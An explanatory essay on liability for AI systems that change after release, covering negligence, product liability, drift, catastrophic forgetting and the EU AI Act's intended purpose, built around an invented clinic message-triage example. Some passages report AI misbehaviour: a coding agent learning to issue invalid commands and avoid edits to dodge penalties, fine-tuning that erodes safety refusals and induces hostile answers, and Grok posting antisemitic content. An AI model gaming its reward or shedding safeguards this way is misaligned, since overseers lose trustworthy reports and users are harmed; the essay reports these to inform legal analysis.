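# Liability for AI systems that change after release

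## What changes after release, and what liability law asks

An AI system's behavior often changes after release. Its developer (whoever builds the model, or an application on top of it) may retrain or update it, the system may store information about its users, or users may discover that it can do something it wasn't sold to do. If the system later injures someone, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) determines who must compensate that person. A judge has to decide what the developer should have foreseen and how much care it owed.

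In England and the United States, someone harmed by a person they have no contract with usually seeks compensation through the law of negligence. The court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, given the harm a reasonable person could foresee. This comparison is fairly easy for a kettle because, apart from wear, the kettle that scalds a customer in October is the same as it was when it left the factory in January.

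An AI system that changes after release may behave differently from one version to the next, so whether its developer could have foreseen an injury depends partly on which version the court considers. A version is the exact state of the system at a given moment, including its instructions, memory, tools and weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training sets and that determine its outputs. Foreseeability also depends on what the system was for and on the date at which the court judges the developer's knowledge. Two judges who agree on every principle of negligence could reach opposite results because one considered the January release and the other the October version.

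### Change in the model, its surroundings and its use

Older AI systems followed rules written by people, so the same input always gave the same output. Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data, and more data can change it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls this capacity "adaptiveness" in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). It notes that a company may retrain a system already in use, either to improve its performance or to give it more tasks.

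A model can also change without anyone releasing an update. In continual learning, its weights keep adjusting after the initial training, in response to data it encounters in use. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) distinguishes two effects that would worry a regulator. Use might give the model a new capacity, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack, or it might change how the model tends to use the capacities it already has, so that a bias the developer had removed comes back. In December 2025, when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use the way a brain does. Narrower cases already existed. The coding company Cursor was updating one of its models several times a day, and several laboratories had added memory features that carry facts about a user from one session to the next. These features don't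 change the weights, but they change what the user gets and so create a new version.

Performance can also fall when nobody has changed the model. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads chest scans, then replaces its scanner. The new images differ slightly in contrast from those the model was trained on, and the system begins to miss tumours. *Drift* means a change over time in how well or how safely a system performs, whether the model changed or its surroundings did. The cause matters a good deal in law, because a patient who sues over the scan reader cannot point to a bad update. The patient has to argue that the developer or the hospital failed to notice the decline.

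People may also use an unaltered system for a different job. As the Law Commission observes, a machine-learning model is not tied strictly to one task. A model that a company sold for drafting letters will probably also answer a question about a rash. It would still score the same as in January on a test of letter-writing, but the tests never covered rashes. The system's function has changed, and a court measures both the system's performance and its developer's care against that function.

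In practice these changes overlap. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance trade, and an insurance agent, by using the tool over time, unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the fault but is the person least able to detect it, while the developer has the expertise but has lost some control over the model. This split between expertise and control causes much of the difficulty in this area, because negligence law tends to place liability on someone who both knew enough to prevent the harm and had the power to do so.

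### An invented example: the message system

The following company, its clinics and its figures are invented.

A company sells 50 clinics a system that marks urgent patient messages so that staff read those first. The company built it on a foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data so that it can serve many uses. Each clinic receives 40 urgent messages a month, or 2,000 across all the clinics. At its release in January, the system marks 95% of urgent messages, so each clinic can expect it to mark 38 a month and miss two.

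Each clinic has its own copy of the system, which retrains every month on the corrections that clinic's staff have made, so the copies become increasingly different. If the first retraining comes in February, the company will have put 450 retrained versions into service after nine rounds, by the end of October, in addition to the version it released.

Staff at one clinic routinely clear one kind of flag. The retraining counts each cleared flag as a correction, so the clinic's copy gradually stops marking messages of that kind. From June it catches 34 of the clinic's 40 urgent messages a month, or 85%, and misses six where it used to miss two. From June to September it misses 24 urgent messages. At the January rate it would have missed eight.

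Staff at the same clinic also start asking the system for medicine doses, and it answers. The company sold it to mark messages, but the underlying model can also answer such questions.

In October, two patients are harmed. One had sent an urgent message that the system did not mark as urgent. The other received the wrong dose after the system gave a member of staff an incorrect figure.

The unmarked message came partly from a habit among the staff and partly from the company's retraining design, through which the model learned that habit. The wrong dose came from a change in how the system was used. The January version might have given the same wrong answer, in which case the monthly retraining did not cause it.

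### The elements of negligence

Much of the English guidance on such cases comes from the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which sets out how existing private law applies to harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version in July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but English courts have followed the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptocurrency, as Fountain Court Chambers noted in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

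The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. The clinic can rely on the terms of its contract with the company, but the patients have no contract with the company and must turn to negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a negligence claimant must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

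A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. The clinic almost certainly owes one to its patients, but it is less clear whether those further up the supply chain do. The classic English authority is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which held the producer of a bottle of ginger beer, rather than the shop that sold it, responsible for the snail inside. The Law Commission accepts that the case extends to long supply chains but finds the duties of each participant in an AI chain "presently unclear". The party nearest the patient can stop using the tool but may have had much less influence over its design than a firm far up the chain that prepared the training data.

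The taskforce's answer depends on how narrow the product is. According to A&O Shearman, the developer of a targeted application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely to exist, be hard for the professional to detect, and cause harm. The message system seems to fit that description fairly well, since an unmarked message looks like every other unmarked message and staff have no prompt to look again. By contrast, Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports the taskforce's view that the developer of a general-purpose foundation model, like the one underneath the message system, is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. American law starts from a wider rule, under which everyone owes reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk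 of physical harm (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is the care that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken. Courts will probably look to industry guidance, expert evidence and the defendant's testing. Behaviour that a machine has learned for itself is harder to judge, because no programmer chose it. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes the taskforce's suggested solution, which is to examine the data that people fed into the system and how they tested its output. For the message system, the court would ask what the company allowed into the monthly retraining and whether it checked each new version before the clinic began to rely on it. The company may have a defence if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult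 to predict how the system failed.

Causation has a factual part and a legal part. The claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. That is hard for the patient whose message went unmarked, because the system missed two urgent messages in 40 even when it was new. The defendant may then argue that a later event broke the chain between its conduct and the injury. In its response to the draft Statement, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026), which speaks for claimants' lawyers, warned against treating a system's learning of new behaviour as such an event. If learning breaks the chain, the injured person may have nobody to sue. The taskforce's comparison of an autonomous AI with a child helps claimants somewhat because, as Mandagere explains, a child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain, even when the child acts deliberately.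 In the example, an argument that learning broke the chain looks weak anyway, because the company designed the system to learn from cleared flags and the system did so.

The remaining question is foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. The word "kind" is important. The taskforce thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer (the organisation that uses a system in its own work) will be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

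The Law Commission tests the idea with the example of a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, it had never caused such an injury in an enormous number of tests, and nobody can discover why it did this time. The Commission doubts that the makers could successfully argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. It is foreseeable that a machine moving around the same rooms as a child might hurt the child. The makers may still avoid liability if they took all reasonable precautions, because they would not have breached their duty of care.

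This reasoning creates a problem for systems that change, which the Commission acknowledges when it remarks that "unexpected outcomes are expected". Everyone knows that a system that learns from its users may learn something bad. If that knowledge makes every resulting harm foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement excludes nothing, and the dispute is only about whether the company took enough care. A court might avoid this result by describing the harm more narrowly. American judges have some room to do so, because van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and point out that courts sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair. Under either approach, the patient whose message went unmarked has the easier case, since a product that looks for urgent messages can be expected to miss some. The patient who received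 the wrong dose must first persuade the court that the company should have expected anyone to ask.

### How strict product liability differs

When harm occurs and nobody was at fault, the person harmed ordinarily bears the loss, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Strict liability for defective products is an exception. The Law Commission's *Product liability* explains that under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, consumers can claim for personal injury and some property damage without proving that anyone was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. Either can be hard to prove in a technical case.

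The court therefore looks at the condition of the product rather than the maker's conduct. A company that tested its system thoroughly and could not have done more may still have to pay. Change after release causes a different problem here, because the court must decide which condition counts. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers gave the taskforce the example of a fridge that catches fire after a software update. Does the time limit for claims run from the sale of the fridge or from the update? Could an update alter the product so much that the original producer is no longer liable?

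These questions may never arise for the two patients. The 1987 Act covers AI inside a physical product, such as a robot, but Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that a system consisting purely of software is unlikely to count as "goods". If the clinics are in England and the message system reaches them over the internet, neither patient can expect to use the Act against the company. The Act might apply if the same model were inside a bedside monitor. American courts have mostly made a similar distinction, though van der Merwe and colleagues add that product liability there mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, in proportions that vary by state. By contrast, a new European Union directive includes software and AI systems in its definition of a product, as Vos (2026) noted in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*.

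English law may follow. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed extending strict liability to software and AI systems, whether built into a device or downloaded, and clarifying who is liable after a substantial modification. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to send final recommendations to Parliament late that year. Unless Parliament changes the Act, a patient in England harmed by software alone will generally have to prove that somebody was careless.

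## Establishing how a system has changed

To prove that somebody was careless, a patient must identify what that person did. This is hard when the system has changed since its release. An expert may find that the message system marked fewer urgent messages in October than in January, but the cause could be the company's retraining, a change in the staff's habits or a new online form that altered how patients write. Each cause would point to a different defendant and leave different evidence.

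### The mechanisms of change

| Change | Who triggers it | Do the weights change? | Can someone undo it? | What trace does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The developer | Yes | Yes, if the developer kept the earlier weights | Training data, dated copies of the weights, test results |
| Learning from live use | Users, through a process the developer built | Yes | An earlier copy can replace the whole model, but removing a single lesson is hard | Records of use, and whichever copies the developer saved |
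| Fine-tuning by a customer | The customer, or a firm building on the model | Yes | Yes, by going back to the original model | The customer's training files and a new set of weights, which the original developer may never see |
| Stored memory | Users, or the system as it works | No | Yes, by deleting the entry | The entries, with dates if the system records them |
| Changed instructions or tools | The developer or the deployer | No | Yes, often within minutes | An edit history, if anyone kept one |
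| Changed inputs to an unchanged model | Often nobody who works on the model | No | Only by restoring the old conditions or adapting the model | Nothing in the model, only the inputs themselves |

The message system belongs in both of the first two rows, because the company schedules the retraining but the clinic's staff supply what the system learns from. In a dispute, the company and the clinic will each stress the other's part, and both descriptions will be accurate. The wrong dose fits none of the rows, since it came from a change in use.

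Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to a particular job. A company can do this with a model it didn't make. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can train them further without telling the company that made the model.

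Developers can also alter weights without any training. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) describes an AI agent at Pinterest that inspects a model, forms a hypothesis about it and edits its weights directly. On the company's image search model, a few edits raised the share of relevant results found among the top ten by up to 15 percentage points. In tests on live users, edited models increased saves per user from that source of results by 8.4% to 10.7%. These edits are written as executable code, so an expert might find them easier to examine than an ordinary training run, which changes many weights at once.

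Product documents do not always make clear which row applies. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses the term *continual learning* even for systems that change only their stored state. A lawyer who reads "continual learning" in a contract should therefore ask what changes. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a developer can delete a document that supplies harmful information, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the model, but doing so also removes everything useful the model has learned since then.

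### How an update changes the weights

Training proceeds in small steps. A program runs an example through the model and measures how far the output is from the one it wants. It then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In a very simple model, the rule for every weight that played a part is:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × error)

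The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. Suppose a toy version of the message system adds up a weight for each phrase it recognises and marks a message as urgent when the total reaches 1. "Ran out" has a weight of 0.8, and "tablets" and "insulin" have 0.4 each. A message with "ran out" and either "tablets" or "insulin" scores 1.2, so the system marks it as urgent.

Staff at the clinic clear the flag on a message about tablets, perhaps because the pharmacy deals with those anyway. The retraining program therefore uses 0 as the correct score, so the error is 1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, both of the message's weights fall by 0.12, to 0.68 and 0.28, and the message now scores 0.96. The month's corrections include a second cleared flag of the same kind. The error is now 0.96, so both weights fall by 0.096, which leaves the weight for "ran out" at 0.584.

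The insulin message now scores 0.584 + 0.4 = 0.984, and the system no longer marks it, although nobody ever cleared a flag about insulin. The two messages shared a weight, so correcting one changed the score of the other. A real model has far more weights and does not simply add up phrases, but its weights also serve many purposes at once, so an update can have effects that nobody asked for.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe the same process at commercial scale. The company retrains its Composer coding agent by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards and calculates an adjustment to all the weights. The company then tests the new version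 and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The model also learned two things that Cursor did not want. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model was not penalized for failing a task if it ended with one. It began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing dropped until the company noticed and changed the reward. In both cases the learning worked as designed, and the fault lay in how people had defined success.

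That choice can be quite precise. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* gives a simplified version of the reward for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when it estimates that *p* is below 25%.

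A threshold of 25% is sensible for code suggestions, where a bad one merely distracts, but it could be dangerous in the message system. Suppose staff keep one in five flags of a certain kind because one in five of those messages is urgent. The expected reward for marking such a message is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the system would learn to stop marking any of them, even the urgent ones. If the company instead set the reward at 0.95 for a kept flag and the penalty at 0.05 for a cleared one, the expected reward would be +0.15 and the marking would continue. A court could examine the company's choice of reward and penalty without understanding how the model works internally. But no choice of numbers would help at a clinic where staff clear every flag of that kind out of habit, because their clicks don't depend on whether the message is urgent.

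### Forgetting

The insulin message is a small example of what computer scientists call catastrophic forgetting. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) defines this as the loss of abilities a model had mastered when it learns a new task, because adjusting the weights to fit new examples destroys the arrangement that gave correct answers to the old ones. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on everything it learned before plus the new material. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this as the current way to update large language models, and as expensive and slow. A company that retrains 50 copies every month therefore has a strong reason to use only that month's new corrections, which is cheaper but makes forgetting more likely.

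*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three learning methods by training them on four simulated parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the methods lost earlier skills when training moved on to new tasks. The third kept its skills as long as enough examples of the old tasks remained in its replay buffer, a store of past experience that training keeps drawing on. Keeping such a store is a common remedy, but a clinic may have good privacy reasons for deleting the old patient messages that the store would need to hold.

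Other methods limit how far the weights can move. *STABLE* (2026) tests one of these on a sequence of 100 image-recognition tasks. Average forgetting reached 4.15% after ten tasks, 8.63% after 50 and 9.88% after 100, so it kept growing, but more slowly. *Learning, Fast and Slow* instead puts task-specific lessons into the text that the model receives, which lets the weights stay closer to their starting values. Its models forgot less than models that learned through their weights alone. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He may be right, but he has a new company that aims to build agents that learn continuously, and the published results so far show only that forgetting can be reduced.

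The best evidence for careful updating comes from *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), which used five years of real records from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model that predicts when machines need maintenance had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones, which were still in production. Bosch's machines produce too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch. The study compared continual learning methods, which try to preserve old knowledge, with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The continual learning methods predicted better and cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives.

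This result can help either side in a negligence claim. It is hard to argue that a developer is careless merely because its system learns after release, since a system that didn't learn might have served its users worse. But the result also suggests that plain fine-tuning on new data is the weaker choice where old cases still matter, and a developer who used it for the message system might have to explain why. The evidence comes from one manufacturer, however, and a lower maintenance bill doesn't show that a system makes fewer rare and dangerous mistakes.

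Averages can hide such mistakes. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests software that plans a car's path, before and after a series of updates. In 576 comparisons on older driving cases, across 12 training runs, the updated planners failed 116 cases they had previously passed and passed 117 they had previously failed. The total number of passes rose by only one, but the result changed in about 40% of comparisons. Some of this was chance, since two runs that differed only in their random starting point disagreed on between 4 and 13 of 56 cases. In the message system, a clinic's copy could miss two of 40 urgent messages before an update and two different ones after it. Its score would still be 95%, but that would not show that the update was harmless to a particular patient.

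The same experiments show that the measured loss depends on which version is used for comparison. The usual measure of forgetting compares a model's final score on a task with its score just after it learned that task. By that measure, the planners had lost almost nothing in one simulated driving test (a change of −0.007, well within the range of chance). Compared with the original planner, before any updates, they had lost 0.135, which was clearly more than chance. In the main run, much of the damage came with the first update, so a measure that starts after the learning leaves it out. Similarly, the troubled clinic's figures stay level from June to September, so a company that compares each month with the one before will see no change from July onwards. It would have to compare them with January's figures to see the fall.

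### Losing safeguards

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing separates the weights that produce safe behaviour from those that produce skill. It imagines a coding assistant whose users push back when it refuses, often for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies them, it will gradually refuse less. The example is hypothetical, but earlier experiments on fine-tuning support the underlying claim.

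In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers that contained nothing intended to cause harm, then tested them with 330 harmful requests. After training on one such collection, the share of requests that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully rose from about 5% to about 32%, and the share for Meta's much smaller Llama 2 model rose from 0.3% to about 16%. A customer who did the same would have done nothing that looks like misuse, and would have had no reason to test whether the model had become less safe.

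Work from 2025 extended the finding. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Zihan Guan and colleagues picked out the 100 most damaging examples in harmless datasets and showed that training on those alone severely weakened the safeguards of seven models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The training data in that case was bad, but a developer who tested only the model's code would have missed this effect.

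These findings bear on the wrong dose. If the underlying foundation model normally declined to give doses, months of retraining on cleared flags might have weakened that tendency and so contributed to the injury after all. Putting the same question to the January version would help settle this, though an expert would have to ask it more than once, since many models give varying answers to the same question.

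### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A drop in a test score does not always mean that a system has become less capable. The best-known dispute about this concerned ChatGPT. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published in July 2023 by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which was possible because OpenAI still offered both. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The share of its code that ran unaltered fell from 52% to 10%.

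Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days that the study had measured behaviour, not ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so the drop in accuracy came from a change in the usual answer, and both versions were bad at the task. Much of the code had failed only because the June version put formatting marks around it, which the test treated as errors. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, a smaller drop than in the original test.

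The reply was right about ability, but the change could still have done harm. A business that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have found in June that its product had stopped working, however good the code was. An injured person is affected by what a system does, whether or not it has lost an ability. The difference between a lost ability and a changed habit matters more when a court asks what the developer could have done, because new instructions can often correct a habit, while restoring an ability usually requires more training.

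The dispute also shows that a test made up of only one kind of case can mislead. The message system's 95% score covers only urgent messages. A copy that marked every message as urgent would score 100% on that test and be useless to the clinic. To establish whether the system has changed, an expert also needs the share of ordinary messages that it wrongly marks as urgent.

### Changes outside the weights

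Changing a system's instructions can alter its behaviour as much as retraining can, and much faster. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI traced this to an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. They included orders not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours and did not involve the underlying language model. Engineers fixed the problem by removing the instructions.

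By xAI's account, an expert who compared Grok's weights before and after the incident would have found no difference. The evidence was in the history of the code. This helps claimants somewhat, because instructions are written in plain language that a judge can read. Carelessness may also be easier to prove, since people wrote the instructions and approved their release.

Stored memory is easy to delete, but it can still make a system's other answers worse. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company databases and writes down what it learns, such as how a business defines a particular figure. On one database, these stored lessons raised accuracy on new questions from 10.5% to 38.6%. After learning from a further 146 questions, the system did better on those but got a net eight fewer right out of 353 earlier ones, even though its weights had not changed.

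The system had a gate that judged each proposed lesson before storing it. Without the gate, accuracy on the new questions fell from 36.3% to 19.9% across all the databases, and correct answers to the earlier questions fell from 269 to 207. A gate like this takes few resources compared with retraining, and it would be easy to establish that a system lacked one. The message system might have benefited from a similar check, such as a rule that a person must review a run of cleared flags before the retraining uses them.

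But a large memory does not prove that a system has changed much. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tests an agent that converts databases from one format to another and records its experience. As the memory grew from nothing to 311 entries, the agent's score against reference answers rose only from 0.141 to 0.155. Only one entry recorded an experience that anyone had verified. A system advertised as self-learning may therefore behave almost exactly as it did on its first day, and a claimant who relies on the label could spend a lot of money looking for a significant change that did not occur.

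Changed inputs are the hardest mechanism to establish, because the developer's records may show nothing unusual. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, the evidence is in the hospital's purchasing file. *InCLAD* (2026), a test of systems that inspect factory products for defects, warns that a system which keeps learning can also accumulate errors if nobody watches for changes in production. The mechanisms then combine, because the inputs change and the system learns from its own mistakes about them.

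### What products did in late 2026

Wilf-Townsend observed in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use, and this still appears to be true. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a comment by Downes published on 27 November 2026, describes models that developers train and then freeze as the norm. The comment discusses a research paper of the same name, about a model that can adjust its own weights. The researchers tested the model by giving it a damaged copy of itself to repair, which is quite different from learning from everyday use by millions of customers.

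Narrower products have gone further in learning from use. Jackson and colleagues report that Tab, the model Cursor updated frequently in 2025, handles over 400 million requests a day. They say that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes between one and a half and two hours, while most other providers release a new model every few months. Daily Dose of Data Science gives March 2026 as the date when Cursor announced that it was doing something similar with Composer, which reads files, runs commands and writes whole pieces of software. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that in June the machine-vision company MVTec released a continual learning feature for adapting its software to changing production lines. The distinction between narrow products that learn from use and general ones that don't is therefore less clear than it was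 a year earlier.

Changes that don't alter the weights are much more common. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups whose business depends on some form of learning after release. It observes that many systems already store memories and revise their own instructions, often with a person approving each change, because these methods are cheap and easy to reverse. Businesses find routine updates to the weights harder to trust. The newsletter guesses that such updates will spread first in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback.

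The message system only partly meets that description. Its volume is high, but a cleared flag may mean that the message wasn't urgent, that a colleague had already phoned the patient, or that someone was tidying the screen at the end of a shift. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, so separate copies for each customer, which make the invented company's records so complicated, may also become more common.

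## Deciding which function the developer is judged against

Comparing versions can show how much a system has changed, but a court also has to decide what the system was for. The message system misses 5% of urgent messages when it is new. Whether that rate is good depends on what happens to the messages the system leaves unmarked.

If staff read every message by the end of the day, use the marks only to choose which to open first, and catch nine in ten of the unmarked urgent messages in time, each clinic overlooks one urgent message every five months on average, and the 50 clinics together overlook ten a month. If staff open only the marked messages and leave the rest until the following week, each clinic overlooks two a month, and the 50 clinics together overlook 100. The same software is probably better than reading messages in the order they arrive when staff use it as a sorting aid, but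 it would be very hard to defend as the only safeguard for sick people.

A clinic can also gradually switch from one practice to the other without telling anyone. Staff who find the marks reliable in February may have stopped reading the unmarked messages by June. The court cannot say how many misses the company should have tolerated or which tests it should have run until it decides which function to judge the company against.

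American courts once had the same problem with cars. In *Evans v General Motors* (1966), a driver died when another car hit the side of his Chevrolet, and his widow argued that the frame gave too little protection. The appeals court rejected her claim because a car's intended purpose did not include collisions. Two years later, in *Larsen v General Motors*, a different appeals court allowed a claim by a driver whose head was struck by the steering column in a head-on crash. It reasoned that although people don't buy cars to crash them, manufacturers know that crashes are common. Both courts applied negligence law to the same manufacturer, but they reached opposite results because they disagreed about what a car is for. The *Larsen* view eventually prevailed.

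### Four candidates

The simplest candidate is the declared purpose, which is what the developer said the system was for. A developer can test for a purpose it has declared, set a price that reflects the risk and buy suitable insurance. If a clinic buys a message sorter and uses it to set doses, it is not obvious why the developer should have tested it for dosing. But the developer writes the declaration. It could advertise "an assistant for your whole clinic" while limiting the product, deep in the terms, to sorting messages "for information only". Almost any use that could hurt someone would then fall outside the declared purpose, even if the advertisement had encouraged it.

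A court could instead include every use that was foreseeable at release, as in *Larsen*. According to LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), American product liability already covers injuries from the foreseeable uses of defective products. This test prevents a developer from excluding obvious uses by defining the system's function narrowly. But both sides can manipulate it through how they describe a use. After an injury, a claimant can call nearly any use foreseeable, because people are known to ask chatbots about all kinds of things. The developer can describe the same use so narrowly (this drug, for a child of this weight, typed into this box) that nobody could have predicted it. The test also excludes uses that became foreseeable only after release, even if they are widely discussed within the company months later.

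Adding the uses that the developer later learned of would solve that problem, and it is fair, at least where the developer still controls the system and can act on what it has learned. But unless the law also counts what the developer should have known, this test would reward developers for not checking how their systems are used, for example by deleting their logs every night. Claimants could also abuse the test by finding one strange question among millions of lines of logs and treating it as notice. A sensible court would want evidence that somebody responsible had seen the use, or that it was common enough for an ordinary review to find.

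The broadest option is to judge the developer against everything the system can do. The argument for this is that the developer chose to build on a model with broad abilities, profits from that choice and may be the only party able to restrict those abilities. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) makes the related argument that manufacturers should remain liable when a product learns a function nobody knew of when it went on sale. Its reason is that the provider governs the data and methods behind the learning, so the new function is not wholly outside the provider's control.

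That argument is persuasive for a function that a company designed its product to acquire, but much less so for every ability a foundation model happens to have. Nobody can list all of those abilities, let alone test them, and a court would have to judge a product sold to sort messages as a tax adviser and a translator as well. Developers would have a reason to remove harmless abilities. They could also use the test in their own defense, by arguing that a system able to do so much cannot be expected to do the job it was sold for especially well.

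The most defensible approach combines the first three. The court starts with the declared purpose, read together with the marketing. It then adds uses that were foreseeable at release, and adds other uses from the date the developer learned of them or should have. What the system can do is evidence of how people were likely to use it, but isn't a function in itself.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

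The AI Act, the European Union's main law regulating AI systems, starts from the purpose the provider declares and takes some precautions against abuse. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Evidence of that intention includes sales material and statements as well as the instructions and technical documentation, so a company can't rely on its terms alone.

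"Performance" means "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", so a system's performance can change when its purpose does, even if its outputs stay the same. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense need not involve bad intentions, so a conscientious nurse who asks the message system for a dose could be misusing it.

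These definitions help determine whether a system is "high-risk", a category that brings duties such as risk management and documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address disclaimers that contradict the marketing. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or the product's positioning promote them. The guidelines are still a draft and will not bind courts even when final.

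Lawyers disagree about how this applies to general-purpose tools. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool like ChatGPT defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. The Commission's reading fits the Act better, since the definition refers to the use intended "by the provider". DLA Piper's argument is stronger where the provider has excluded the use everywhere, not only in the small print. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) acknowledges that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to discern.

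The draft also gives less weight to the difference between a sorting aid and a sole safeguard. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the Commission holds that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether it is high-risk. That may be reasonable for a regulator, who has to classify a product before anyone uses it. But a judge in a negligence case knows what happened afterwards, and would ask whether staff were reading the unmarked messages.

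Under the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*). The same happens to a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original company is then no longer the provider of that particular system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* illustrates this with Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant. If Microsoft's policy forbade using Copilot to filter job applications and an employer used it to screen CVs anyway, the employer would have changed the purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies may not realise they have become providers.

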